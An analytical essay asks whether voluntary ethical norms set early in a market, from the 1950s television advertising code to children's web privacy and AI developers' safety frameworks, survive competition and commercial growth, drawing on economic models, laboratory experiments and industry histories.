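# Do ethical design norms set early in a market survive commercial growth?

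## What an early design norm is and how to tell whether it survived

An early design norm is a voluntary limit on how a product treats its users, adopted by firms or public bodies while the market is young. In 1952, for example, American broadcasters agreed to cap the minutes of advertising in a television program. A children's website that asked for a parent's permission in 1996 before collecting a child's name and address was also following such a norm, because no American law yet required it. Since 2023, several AI developers have promised to hold a model back until they have certain safeguards in place.

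Young markets usually change after firms make these promises, as audiences grow, investors want a return, and rivals arrive who never promised anything. People who work on products for children still put a lot of hope in acting early. *Beyond the Engagement Trap*, an essay from the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, a research group on children's media, expresses the hope that designers of AI for children can intervene "before the default approach scales". That hope makes sense only if early norms tend to outlast the growth that follows.

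### Norms, laws, marketing claims and habits

NARTB's *The Television Code* (1952), the rulebook of the American broadcasters' trade association, took effect on March 1, 1952. It allowed six minutes of advertising in an hour-long program at the most valuable times of day and seven minutes at other times. It also called on stations to use "the utmost care and discrimination" over advertising near children's programs. Stations that subscribed could display a seal of good practice, and could leave by sending a letter of resignation. No statute required any of this, but broadcasters had reason to expect one. Time magazine reported that they had drawn up their code "before the government got around to it". A norm is "voluntary" here if no law made for the purpose obliges the firm to follow it, even if it was adopted under pressure, as many were.

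Unlike a law, a norm is something a firm can stop following without legal penalty. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires sites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. A site that was already asking for parents' consent in 1996 could have stopped then without breaking any such law, but by 2001 it could not.

Unlike a marketing claim, a norm rules out particular conduct, so a firm can be caught breaking it. An AI company that calls its model "safe" is making a marketing claim. A safety framework is closer to a norm. It is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a key part of these frameworks consists of "if-then commitments", under which the developer applies stated safeguards if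 a model reaches a stated capability. But a commitment with enough qualifications becomes a marketing claim, because nobody can tell whether the developer has broken it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks and found that most hedge the promise to pause development with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

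Habits are harder to tell apart from norms because they can look the same from outside. A television station that ran few advertisements at dawn because no sponsor wanted the slot was not following a norm against advertising then. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates the two by whether people's conduct depends on what others do and think. People wear warm coats in winter whatever their neighbors do, so that is a habit. They follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should too. As a rough check, she asks what people would do if most of those around them behaved differently.

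Some firms keep a limit out of conviction, whatever their rivals do. Bicchieri would class that as a moral injunction rather than a social norm, but it still counts as an early design norm here. The difference matters because a firm that keeps a limit only while its rivals keep it is likely to drop it as soon as one of them drops it.

### Wording, practice and share of the market

A norm can survive in its wording, in what the product does, and in the share of the market it covers. Successive editions of a code or policy show whether the wording has changed. To check practice, someone has to count the advertisements or examine what data a site collects. The share of the market depends on how many users are with firms that follow the norm, which is often the hardest figure to find.

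Researchers who study norms between states have had the same difficulty. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a survey chapter, lists legal standing, compliance and agreement among the parties as separate measures of a norm's strength, and notes that assessments have often reached competing conclusions.

A company's practice can easily differ from its written commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that the AI company xAI released its model Grok 4 without the customary model report, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A firm may also do more in private than it is willing to put in writing.

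A count of signatures is most misleading as a measure of how much of the market a norm covers. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI developers published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues name six more that had promised frameworks but not published them, and add that the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. Membership figures for television are misleading in a similar way. According to an account from the 1950s on the website History Matters, the broadcasters' association included 267 stations and all four national networks. But members did not have to subscribe to the association's code, so those figures don't show how much of television it covered.

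To see how far the measures can diverge, suppose that 100,000 children use drawing apps, all made by three firms that have published the same rule against advertising. Six years later, two million children use drawing apps, and the market looks like this.

| Firm | Published rule | What a child sees | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | No advertising | No advertising | 200,000 |
| Birch | No advertising | Toy-brand characters that toy makers pay Birch to include | 600,000 |
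| Cedar | Withdrawn | Advertisements between drawings | 1,200,000 |

Alder began with 50,000 users, kept its word and quadrupled in size, so its founders can truthfully say that the norm survived. The norm still covers 800,000 children, or 40 percent of the market, according to the published rules, but only 10 percent according to what appears on screen. Twice as many children now draw without advertising as at the start. All of these statements are true. To judge whether norms survive commercial growth, though, the figure to use is the fall from 100 percent to 10 percent, because the question is about how the grown market treats its users rather than whether one honest firm remains in it.

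### Four outcomes

Cases end in one of four ways.

- Kept: the rule still stands, practice matches it, and firms that follow it serve most of the grown market.
- Eroded: the norm has weakened in its wording, in practice or in its share of the market, and nothing has replaced it.
- Codified: a legislature or regulator has turned the norm into a rule that it can enforce.
- Confined to a protected part of the market: the norm holds in full, but only where something such as public money shields the provider from the cost of keeping it, meaning the revenue, speed or market share that a firm gives up by following a norm.

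In the invented market, the norm has eroded. If taxes funded Alder and it didn't need advertisers, the norm would instead be "confined", and Alder's good conduct would be little evidence of what a commercial firm would do in its place.

A norm can pass through several of these states. It may erode first and then become law because it eroded, so that it ends up codified but users went unprotected in the meantime. Codification can also be partial. California now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to justify any material change to it within thirty days, but most of the framework's content remains voluntary, and each developer still chooses its own limits.

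### When a revision is erosion

Norms written for a young market need revising, and the people who write them usually know it, so the number of revisions doesn't measure how far a norm has eroded. NARTB called its code a "living, flexible and continuing document" and told its board to reconsider all of it at least once a year. By June 1976 the association, now named the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), had reached the nineteenth edition, according to the list at the front of NAB's *The Television Code* (1976).

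A better test is whether the new rule protects users less than the old one would have in the same circumstances. Suppose a station replaces "three minutes of advertising in a half-hour program" with "a reasonable amount". Even if it keeps running three minutes for years, the wording has eroded, because viewers can no longer tell when the station goes over. Whether good reasons justified the change is a separate question.

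*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) sets out a procedure for making this kind of comparison between versions of AI safety frameworks. Zhu traced each commitment in one version to its counterpart in the next and coded it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated to another document. Zhu counted commitments with no earlier counterpart as added. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Changing "must" to "may" therefore counts as a weakening, even if no other word changes. Checking for relocation avoids counting a commitment as removed when the firm has only moved it.

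Zhu then asked whether a reader of the developer's own announcement would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Zhu found that three quarters of the traced changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The method is more reliable than the exact percentages, because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently.

How people argue about a norm is also evidence of whether it has survived. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) compared disputes over the international whaling ban with disputes over the responsibility to protect, the principle that states should act against mass atrocities. Arguments about whether a norm applied to a given situation tended to clarify it, while arguments that the norm itself was wrong tended to weaken it. On the paper's account, a norm is stable while compliance stays fairly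 high and the parties still describe breaches as breaches, and it is eroding once breaches spread and nobody describes them that way.

This also applies to markets, with one reservation. A firm usually interprets its own rule, so arguing about how the rule applies can leave it with no effect, even if no one challenges the rule itself. For example, Birch, in the invented market, would say that a toy-brand character is not an advertisement.

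The signs can also conflict. In September 2023 the AI developer Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026, arguing that a pause by one company would only let less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the company explained the change at length and kept its existing safeguards, and that the old policy already contained an escape clause. They came to prefer an open withdrawal to a promise the company would not have kept. By the test above, the wording of the norm had eroded at that date, but the practice had not.

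### What case histories miss

Broken promises are better documented than kept ones because they lead to complaints, hearings and lawsuits. If a firm promises not to run advertisements and keeps that promise for twenty years, nobody files a report about it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann observe that norms often become visible only when someone violates or contests them.

Quiet compliance with a norm rarely leaves a record, so any collection of famous cases probably overstates how often norms fail. The television code did leave some evidence of compliance. According to an account in CHNM's *Domesticating Television in the 1950s*, stations had responded immediately whenever the code's review board made a suggestion, so nobody had brought formal charges, which could have led to a station losing its seal. This is weak evidence, because there would also have been no charges if the board had never looked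 hard.

Other early norms existed only because nobody could yet make money by breaking them. A website with two thousand visitors and no buyer for their data gives up nothing by promising not to sell it. If the site grows and starts selling data, it will seem to have abandoned a principle, though it may never have had much of one. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar doubt about AI companies. On 16 of their 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, perhaps because companies find it easier to publish ambitious commitments when they are under less pressure to carry them out. They also allow a more charitable reading, that the leading developers have something to learn from the others.

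A norm's survival should be counted from the date when keeping it first required a company to give something up. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) dates OpenAI's safety framework to 2023. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pause development of a model whose hacking ability reached a "Critical" level. No model made that commitment relevant until August 7, 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out such abilities in a model called Astra. The three years of apparent compliance before that date are therefore very weak evidence that the norm survived.

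### Timeline of the cases

- 1952–1983, television advertising: the American broadcasters' code takes effect in March 1952. The association gives it up in 1982–83 after a federal antitrust suit, and in 1990 Congress caps advertising in children's programs by law.
- 1969, public-service television: *Sesame Street* begins on noncommercial stations in the United States.
- 1997–2000, the children's web: the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sets out its view of data collection by the site KidsCom in 1997. Congress passes COPPA in 1998, and the rules under it take effect in April 2000.
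- 1998–2000, Google: its founders warn in a 1998 paper that advertising biases search engines, and the company begins selling search advertising in 2000.
- 2014–2025, WhatsApp: Facebook buys the messaging service, whose founders had promised to carry no advertising, in 2014. Advertisements appear in the app in 2025.
- 2015–2019, YouTube: YouTube Kids opens in February 2015. In September 2019 Google agrees to pay $170 million to settle charges that YouTube collected children's data without parents' consent.
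- 2023–2026, Anthropic: the company publishes its pause commitment in September 2023 and drops it in February 2026.
- 2023–2026, OpenAI: the company publishes its framework in 2023. On August 18, 2026 it reports a two-week pause in part of its training in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and on September 1 it concludes in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra has reached the Critical level.
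- 2024–2026, AI safety frameworks in law: developers make their commitments in Seoul in 2024, and California's law on frameworks takes effect on January 1, 2026.

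## How competition changes the cost of keeping a norm

A firm that adopted a norm when its market was young has to decide again every year whether to go on keeping it. If it cares only about its earnings, it has reason to keep the norm as long as

cost of keeping ≤ reputational gain + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty).

The reputational gain is what the firm earns because customers, employees or investors prefer a firm that keeps the norm. The penalty for breaking the norm may be a fine, a lost lawsuit or expulsion from a trade association. An owner who values behaving well for its own sake will accept a somewhat higher cost than the gain and the penalty justify.

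Competition can raise both the cost of keeping a norm and the reputational gain from keeping it. The cost rises when rivals who ignore the norm use the money or time they save to win customers. The gain can rise because customers who dislike a breach have another firm to go to. Much of the disagreement about whether competition is good for ethics is about which effect is larger.

### Four firms and one norm

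Suppose four firms would each earn 100 if none of them followed the norm, and following it costs each firm 5. A firm that drops the norm takes 6 from every firm that still keeps it, perhaps by spending its extra advertising revenue on a better product. If all four keep the norm, each earns 95. If one drops it, that firm saves 5 and takes 6 from each of its three rivals, so it earns 118 and each rival earns 89.

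The table shows one firm's earnings, depending on how many of its rivals keep the norm. In the last two columns, each firm that drops the norm also lowers every firm's earnings by 3 through lost public trust.

| Rivals keeping the norm | Firm keeps it | Firm drops it | Keeps it, with lost trust | Drops it, with lost trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95 | 118 | 95 | 115 |
| 2 | 89 | 112 | 86 | 106 |
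| 1 | 83 | 106 | 77 | 97 |
| 0 | 77 | 100 | 68 | 88 |

Without the loss of trust, the firm earns 23 more by dropping the norm in every row, so it doesn't need to guess what its rivals will do. Only 5 of the 23 comes from saving the expense of following the norm. The other 18 comes from competition, because the firm either gains 6 from each of its three rivals or stops losing 6 to them. On the same assumptions, a firm with nine rivals would gain 59 by dropping the norm, and a firm with none would gain 5.

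If there is no reputational gain and the firm has a 25 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed 92, almost a year's earnings, to make keeping the norm worthwhile. Doubling the chance of detection would halve the penalty needed to 46.

The firms have no reason to set up such a penalty themselves. Once all four drop the norm, each earns 100 instead of 95, and users bear any harm that follows. If the four met to discuss the norm, they would agree to abandon it. The penalty has to come from outside, for instance from a regulator or parents who organize a boycott.

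If all four firms drop the norm, the loss of public trust leaves each with 88 instead of 95. Yet each still gains 20 by defecting, because it bears only 3 of the damage to trust and its rivals bear the other 9. Economists call this a collective action problem. The firms now have a reason to police one another, and each could pay up to 7 for inspectors and be no worse off than if the norm collapsed.

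Even a small loss of trust, anything above 1.25 per defection, leaves the firms worse off when all of them drop the norm. But a single firm would keep the norm without policing only if the loss exceeded 23. Between those two figures, firms will want a code with penalties and will also be tempted to break it.

### Shleifer's argument about competition and greed

None of the four firms is greedier than the others. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread, such as child labor, bribery and the manipulation of company earnings. He assumes that a firm's owner values ethical conduct but treats it like most other goods, buying more of it when income is higher. Suppose a rival hires children because their wages are lower. The rival can then lower its prices, which reduces the owner's income and therefore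 how much the owner will give up to avoid hiring children.

The argument applies only when the unethical practice saves or earns money, as Shleifer's treatment of bribery shows. Some bribes reduce the tax or tariff a firm owes. A firm that pays them can undercut honest rivals, so competition between firms spreads the practice. Other bribes are an extra charge for a permit the firm is already entitled to. These raise its costs, so it has a reason to report them. (Shleifer adds that officials who compete to buy lucrative posts can spread both kinds.) By the same reasoning, competition does not threaten a design norm that costs a firm nothing.

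Shleifer expects moral pressure to work best on firms with profits to spare. Protesters can persuade Nike not to hire children because its brand lets it charge more than its costs, and the wealthiest universities can afford to turn down some commercial work. He writes, "The richer the competitor, the more it will pay for being ethical." A small manufacturer without that margin may agree with the protesters and still be unable to do what they ask. He also doubts that customers will eventually reward firms that refuse unethical practices, since those firms may fail before that happens, and he thinks governments with weak enforcement will often fail to stop practices that cut costs.

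He is nevertheless optimistic, because competition makes societies richer over time and he expects richer people to pay more for ethical behavior, both as buyers and through their governments. Bartling, Valero and Weber tested the claim about buyers in a laboratory market (*Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?*). Six participants acted as firms, six as consumers and six as bystanders who lost money when a consumer bought a cheaply made product. After ten rounds, the experimenters raised the incomes of some consumers. Those consumers bought more of the less harmful products, but the effect was large and statistically significant only when the rise was substantial, roughly comparable to China's growth in GDP per person between 2006 and 2017. Firms also took part of what consumers were willing to pay as a higher markup. So the long-run effect seems real, but it would be slow to help a firm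 whose rivals are undercutting it this year.

### A race in which the first to finish wins

The pressure is greater when being first matters more than being good. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, and notes that the model also fits other races with a large prize for the winner.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

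Start with the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/μ. The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

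s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least en.

When μ = 1 and hostility between teams is e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If the two teams are half as hostile (e = 0.5), both choose complete safety. Raising μ also reduces the danger, because it makes skill matter more relative to skipped precautions.

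Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. When two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1 know nothing about capabilities, both are completely safe. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is about 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If both capabilities are public, the chance rises to about 42 percent, because the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its rival is.

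More teams usually mean more danger. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

In this model a disaster hurts every team equally, so no team can profit from harm that falls only on outsiders, yet the teams still cut precautions. This makes it a harsher version of the four firms' loss of trust, but it depends on a large prize for finishing first. Many markets have no such prize. A children's app, for example, can arrive three years late and still do well, and we can learn little from the model about norms in that kind of market.

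### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked how AI companies could avoid such a race. Under their narrow definition, a company cooperates if it keeps spending an acceptable amount on safety, security and the study of social effects, on the understanding that others will too. It can still compete in everything else.

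Suppose a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p. Let a be what it earns if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects while the rival cooperates, and d if both defect. It should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Askell and colleagues draw five factors from this inequality. Cooperation is easier when companies trust each other more (higher p), gain more from cooperating together (higher a), lose less from cooperating alone (higher b), gain less from defecting alone (lower c), and suffer more if all defect (lower d).

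Trust between rivals isn't enough by itself to make a firm cooperate. If the three rivals in the table are treated as acting together, and lost trust is included, a is 95, b is 68, c is 115 and d is 88. The firm then does better by defecting even if it is certain that the others will cooperate. If customers punish a lone defector, so that c falls from 115 to 90, cooperating becomes the better choice once p, the chance that the others cooperate, is above 80 percent. A credible announcement or an outside inspection could then lead firms to cooperate by raising each firm's confidence in the others.

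Some features of AI development make the inequality harder to satisfy. If two companies are nearly tied, a small saving in time may decide which one leads, so both have more to gain from defecting, and each knows this about the other. Distrust can also reinforce itself, because a company that visibly trusts its rival less gives the rival a reason to trust it less.

Some factors can make a norm easier to keep under competition. Companies compete repeatedly, so one that cuts corners today can expect retaliation tomorrow, and Askell and colleagues warn that a one-round model therefore tends to be too pessimistic. They also doubt that the first company to market always has the advantage, since a later one can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They attribute the lack of a similar race in established industries such as pharmaceuticals to regulation, lawsuits, industry rules and customer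 pressure, which together make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Industries sometimes create part of this pressure themselves, as American nuclear operators did when they began inspecting one another's plants.

### Experiments on markets and morals

The firms discussed so far changed their conduct because their incentives changed. Taking part in a market may also make people care less about the harm they do. If so, competition would weaken a firm's convictions as well as its margins, and moral pressure would have less effect.

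In the best-known experiment on this question, published in 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the experimenters bought and cared for the ones participants spared. Some participants chose alone between taking 10 euros and saving the mouse. Others bargained in pairs, as a buyer and a seller, over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. Of the 124 people who chose alone, 46 percent took the money. Of the 36 sellers, 72 percent were willing to trade for 10 euros or less.

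In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) noticed that people who chose alone in the original experiment had decided once, while the pairs had bargained over ten rounds. The researchers ran a new experiment in Zurich with 666 participants. The stake was a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery instead of a mouse's life, and participants who took the money caused the donation to be withheld. The researchers first reproduced the original gap. Of those who chose alone and once, 41 percent would accept 10 francs or less, compared with 75 percent in a ten-round market. They then tested the two missing combinations. The figure was 42 percent in a one-round market. Among people who chose alone for ten rounds, it was 69 percent, which was not significantly different from the 75 percent in the ten-round market.

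On this evidence, repetition explains the gap, and the market adds little or nothing. Part of the effect comes from the measure, which classed people by the lowest price they would accept in any round. But repetition still made a difference when the researchers used each person's median price instead. About 60 percent of those who chose alone for ten rounds changed their price at least once, and these people accounted for the whole difference. Participants did not become steadily less moral over the ten rounds. The researchers tentatively suggest that doing good in one round may have made people feel free to do worse in another. This is discouraging for a firm that has to keep a promise every quarter, even if markets don't damage morals, because each quarter is another chance to lapse.

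Falk and Szech had also seen prices fall in a larger market and took this as a further sign of moral decay. Sutter, Huber and colleagues tested that interpretation with 640 students in *Where to look for the morals in markets?* (2019). In half of their markets, each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccine, and in the other half trading harmed nobody. They also varied the number of buyers and sellers. Prices depended mainly on which side outnumbered the other, and Falk and Szech's market had two more sellers than buyers. Moral concern reduced the number of trades, because people who objected to the harm stayed out of the market, but the remaining trades could still be at low prices.

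An experiment closer to a consumer market gave a more hopeful result. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015), firms chose between a cheap production method that harmed a third party and a more expensive one that reduced the harm. In Switzerland, many firms and consumers kept choosing the less harmful product, and consumers paid more for it. *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets* (Bartling, Valero and Weber, 2019) found the same behavior, with only a slight difference between harm that fell on one person and harm spread over many. This matters for digital products, where the harm to any one user is often small. In both experiments, however, buyers could see which product did harm.

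The largest test used many experimental designs so that its result wouldn't depend on the peculiarities of one. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to propose online experiments that compared people who were competing with people who were not. They ran 45 of the designs, with about 400 participants each and 18,123 in total. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and could earn a bonus by reporting more than a rival. In another, they competed at a task and then decided how much to give to charity. In the pooled results, competition made behavior slightly less moral, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If behavior follows a bell curve, the average competitor behaved about as morally as someone at the 47th percentile of the people who weren't competing.

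The results varied widely between designs. Huber and colleagues calculate that the effect in a single design chosen at random could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.48 to 0.31 standard deviations. The half of the designs that other teams had rated higher for quality showed no clear effect. One striking experiment, whether on mice or leprosy patients, is therefore weak evidence on its own. The participants were also all strangers online, playing for small sums.

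The average effect may be small because competition affects winners and losers differently. In an article republished by Medical Xpress (2023), one of the 45 teams reported that the losers of its number-guessing game became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners didn't change. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, and nobody had yet replicated it, but the result fits Shleifer's account, in which an owner gives up ethical conduct when income falls.

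None of these experiments tests the whole of Shleifer's argument. A participant who refuses to trade earns less, but a firm that refuses for long enough may close and lose its customers to firms that did not refuse. Competition could therefore remove a norm from a market without making anyone in it less moral.

### Rivals as a check on firms

Facebook's history gives some support to the opposite view, that firms keep norms because they have rivals. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, argues that the market for social networks was highly competitive when Facebook entered it, and that networks competed partly on privacy. In an interview in Naked Capitalism's *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook You Need to Know About* (2019), Srinivasan says that once Facebook had gained market power, it revoked users' right to vote on changes to its privacy rules and began using its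 "Like" buttons to track people. Srinivasan sees this as a monopolist raising its price, with the increase taking the form of more surveillance because Facebook charged no money.

An early Facebook user writing in Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (2019) had not understood the company's statements as promises. The objection is fair where Facebook said only in general terms that it cared about privacy, which was a marketing claim rather than a norm. Users' right to vote was more definite, and they could tell when Facebook removed it.

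As Facebook came to dominate its market, it also grew and built up an advertising business that made data about users more valuable. It might have dropped the same limits, perhaps sooner, with three strong rivals still in the market, and one company's history isn't enough to rule that out.

Askell and colleagues set out the general case for competing on safety, an old argument in the economics of product safety. If customers know how safe each product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. The firm that sold it also loses its reputation and may face lawsuits. Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top" among AI developers is a version of this argument.

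Suppose customers notice when one of the four firms drops the norm, and some leave. Instead of taking 6 from each rival that keeps the norm, the firm now loses 2 to each. Dropping the norm still saves 5, but the firm loses 6 across its three rivals, so it does better to keep the norm. The norm then needs no enforcement, and additional rivals make it safer. A firm with no rivals would lose no customers by dropping the norm and would save the 5. This is a simplified version of Srinivasan's account of Facebook. Shleifer could reply that the owners of a firm without rivals can also best afford to follow their conscience, so the outcome there depends on whether they believe in the norm.

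Companies can therefore compete on safety only if customers can detect a breach, care about it and can leave. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI meets these conditions. Buyers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developer may misjudge it. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Children's products have a similar problem. The child using an app usually doesn't choose or pay for it, and a parent can't see data collection by looking at the screen.

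*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022) presents a theoretical model in which intense competition doesn't crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of what they do, despite the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. Profitable suppliers behave as they otherwise would. But highly ethical suppliers and nonprofits may have to lower their standards, and Dewatripont and Tirole suggest that these may need protection. If they are right, the average firm's behavior is a poor guide to how competition affects the strictest early norms.

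### Evidence that would separate the two views

The timing of a norm's decline would help show whether competition weakens norms or sustains them. If competition makes norms too expensive, a norm should weaken soon after a firm that never adopted it begins taking customers from the others, whereas if competition holds firms to their norms, it should weaken after the last serious rival has gone. Telling these explanations apart would require cases in which the number of rivals changed but the source of revenue did not, such as a merger between two firms that both relied on subscriptions.

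It also matters which firm abandons a norm first, because Shleifer's argument suggests it will be the one with the thinnest margins, while Srinivasan's suggests it will be the market leader. If struggling firms gave up a norm while the leader kept it, that would be hard to reconcile with the view that dominance is the main danger.

Data on where customers go after a public breach would be more direct evidence, since they would show whether a company that breaks the norm gains or loses customers. Surveys are a poor substitute. Shleifer remarked about child labor that most people want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them, but survey respondents can say they care without paying more for shoes.

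Perhaps the cleanest comparison is between two norms at the same firm, one that users can observe and one that they can't, because the owners, rivals and source of revenue are the same for both. Suppose a children's website has promised to limit both its advertising and the data it collects, and the two promises cost it about the same. If the firm keeps its promises because customers hold it to them, the limit on advertising should last longer, since parents can count the advertisements. If both promises fail at about the same time, cost pressure is the more likely explanation.

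## Who pays: public-service and advertising-funded children's television

The cost of keeping a norm depends partly on how a firm is funded. Children's television is a good example because advertisers, taxpayers and parents have all paid for programs aimed at the same children. A limit that is expensive for a station funded by advertising can cost a grant-funded producer almost nothing.

### How funding shapes a program

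A commercial station gives its programs away and sells advertisers the chance to reach the people watching. Its customers are therefore the advertisers, and it tracks the size of its audience, adjusted for age and spending power, more closely than any other figure.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, wrote in *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996) that stations earn less from child audiences because they are smaller than general ones. Educational programs do even worse because they tend to suit a narrow range of ages. A lesson in counting to ten bores a nine-year-old who would watch a cartoon with a younger sister. Small audiences with little buying power also have no good way to show a station how much they want a program. A station that still broadcasts a lot of educational material is at a disadvantage against a rival that broadcasts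 very little.

Advertisers also value some age groups of children more than others. Geraldine Laybourne, then president of the cable channel Nickelodeon, said commercial channels had not produced more preschool programs like *Sesame Street* because "the economics just aren't there." She said advertisers were less interested in children aged two to five than in those aged six to ten (Walsh, 1989, *Educational Programs ‘Flourish’ on PBS*).

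A hypothetical example shows what happens when a station's audience splits. Advertisers pay the station $20 for every thousand viewers. A cartoon costs $100,000 an episode and draws 3 million children of all ages. An educational program for preschoolers costs $70,000 an episode and draws 1 million. The station shows each episode four times, with the same audience each time. Then a new cable channel takes half of each program's viewers.

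| Profit per episode | Cartoon | Educational program |
|---|---|---|
| Before the split | $140,000 | $10,000 |
| After the split | $20,000 | −$30,000 |

By showing the educational program instead of the cartoon, the station gives up $130,000 an episode before the split and only $50,000 after it, so by that measure the norm has become cheaper. But the program used to make a little money, and now it loses $30,000 an episode, which the station must cover from elsewhere. An owner who believes in the program can accept low profits for years but can't cover losses indefinitely, and the cartoon that might have paid for them now earns much less. As in Shleifer's argument, the owner may drop the program without believing in it any less.

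A grant-funded producer has a different customer, the government department or foundation that awards the grants. It usually wants evidence that children learned something, or that the program reached the children it was meant for. If half the audience leaves, this year's budget stays the same, but spending per child doubles, and the funder will raise that when the grant comes up for renewal.

### Unsponsored programs and the sale of television sets

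Around 1950, many children's programs on American networks had no sponsor. Broadcasters called such programs "sustaining", a term from radio. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Sustaining Program* explains that stations and networks first offered them to attract audiences to a new medium. In about 1949, the television trade guide Ross Reports listed two CBS children's shows as sustaining, including *The Chuck Wagon*, whose host gave children tips and then introduced a Western. A third CBS show in the listing, the puppet serial *Lucky Pup*, was about to gain two sponsors, a sneaker maker and a toothpaste maker.

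Unsponsored programs still earned money for the industry by helping to sell television sets. RCA, which owned NBC, also made sets. According to Television Academy's *Children and Television*, children's programs were a heavily promoted selling point and filled up to 27 hours of the networks' schedules by 1951. Some were made with obvious care. On *Ding Dong School*, which NBC carried from 1952 to 1956, low cameras showed everything from a small child's eye level, and the host kept a pace a preschooler could follow.

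Children's programs could help sell television sets only while many families still lacked one. Fewer than 10 percent of American homes had a set in 1950 and well over 90 percent had one by 1965, according to the media scholar David Buckingham's *The children's market in context*. Children's programs then had to justify their place through advertising revenue, and afternoon advertisers preferred to reach housewives. Networks increasingly confined children's shows to Saturday mornings, when they assumed fewer adults would be watching, according to Buckingham's *Modernising (and resisting) marketing*. During the 1960s cheap animation replaced most other kinds of program in that slot, which proved unexpectedly profitable.

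The networks had never promised not to sell to children, so this does not show the decline of an early norm. *Lucky Pup* took sponsors when it could get them. An unsponsored show in 1949 was like the station in the opening section that ran few advertisements at dawn because no advertiser wanted the slot.

Other shows of the period were more commercial than later ones. Indiana University Libraries' *The Business of Early Children's Television* describes *Rootie Kazootie*, a puppet show whose characters recommended bread, candy bars and Coca-Cola in the middle of the story. In one episode the puppet hero writes a letter containing "sweet words" about the sponsor's bread. NBC executives worried about the amount of selling in *Howdy Doody*, a bigger rival to *Rootie Kazootie*. Having characters advertise products during the story fell out of favor soon after *Rootie Kazootie* ended in 1954, because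 actors refused to deliver the advertisements. So at least one limit, the separation of a show's characters from its sales pitches, grew stronger as the market grew, which a comparison starting only from the unsponsored shows would miss.

### Educational programs on the commercial networks

Squire Rushnell, who ran children's television at ABC from 1973 to 1989, produced the best series of figures on what advertising-funded networks did next. The FCC's *Policies and Rules Concerning Children's Television Programming* (1995) reports his count of the weekly hours of children's programs that the three big networks had designed to be educational.

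| Year | Hours a week, three networks combined |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 9¾ |
| 1980 | 11¼ |
| 1990 | 1¾ |
| 1994–95 (planned) | 5¾ |

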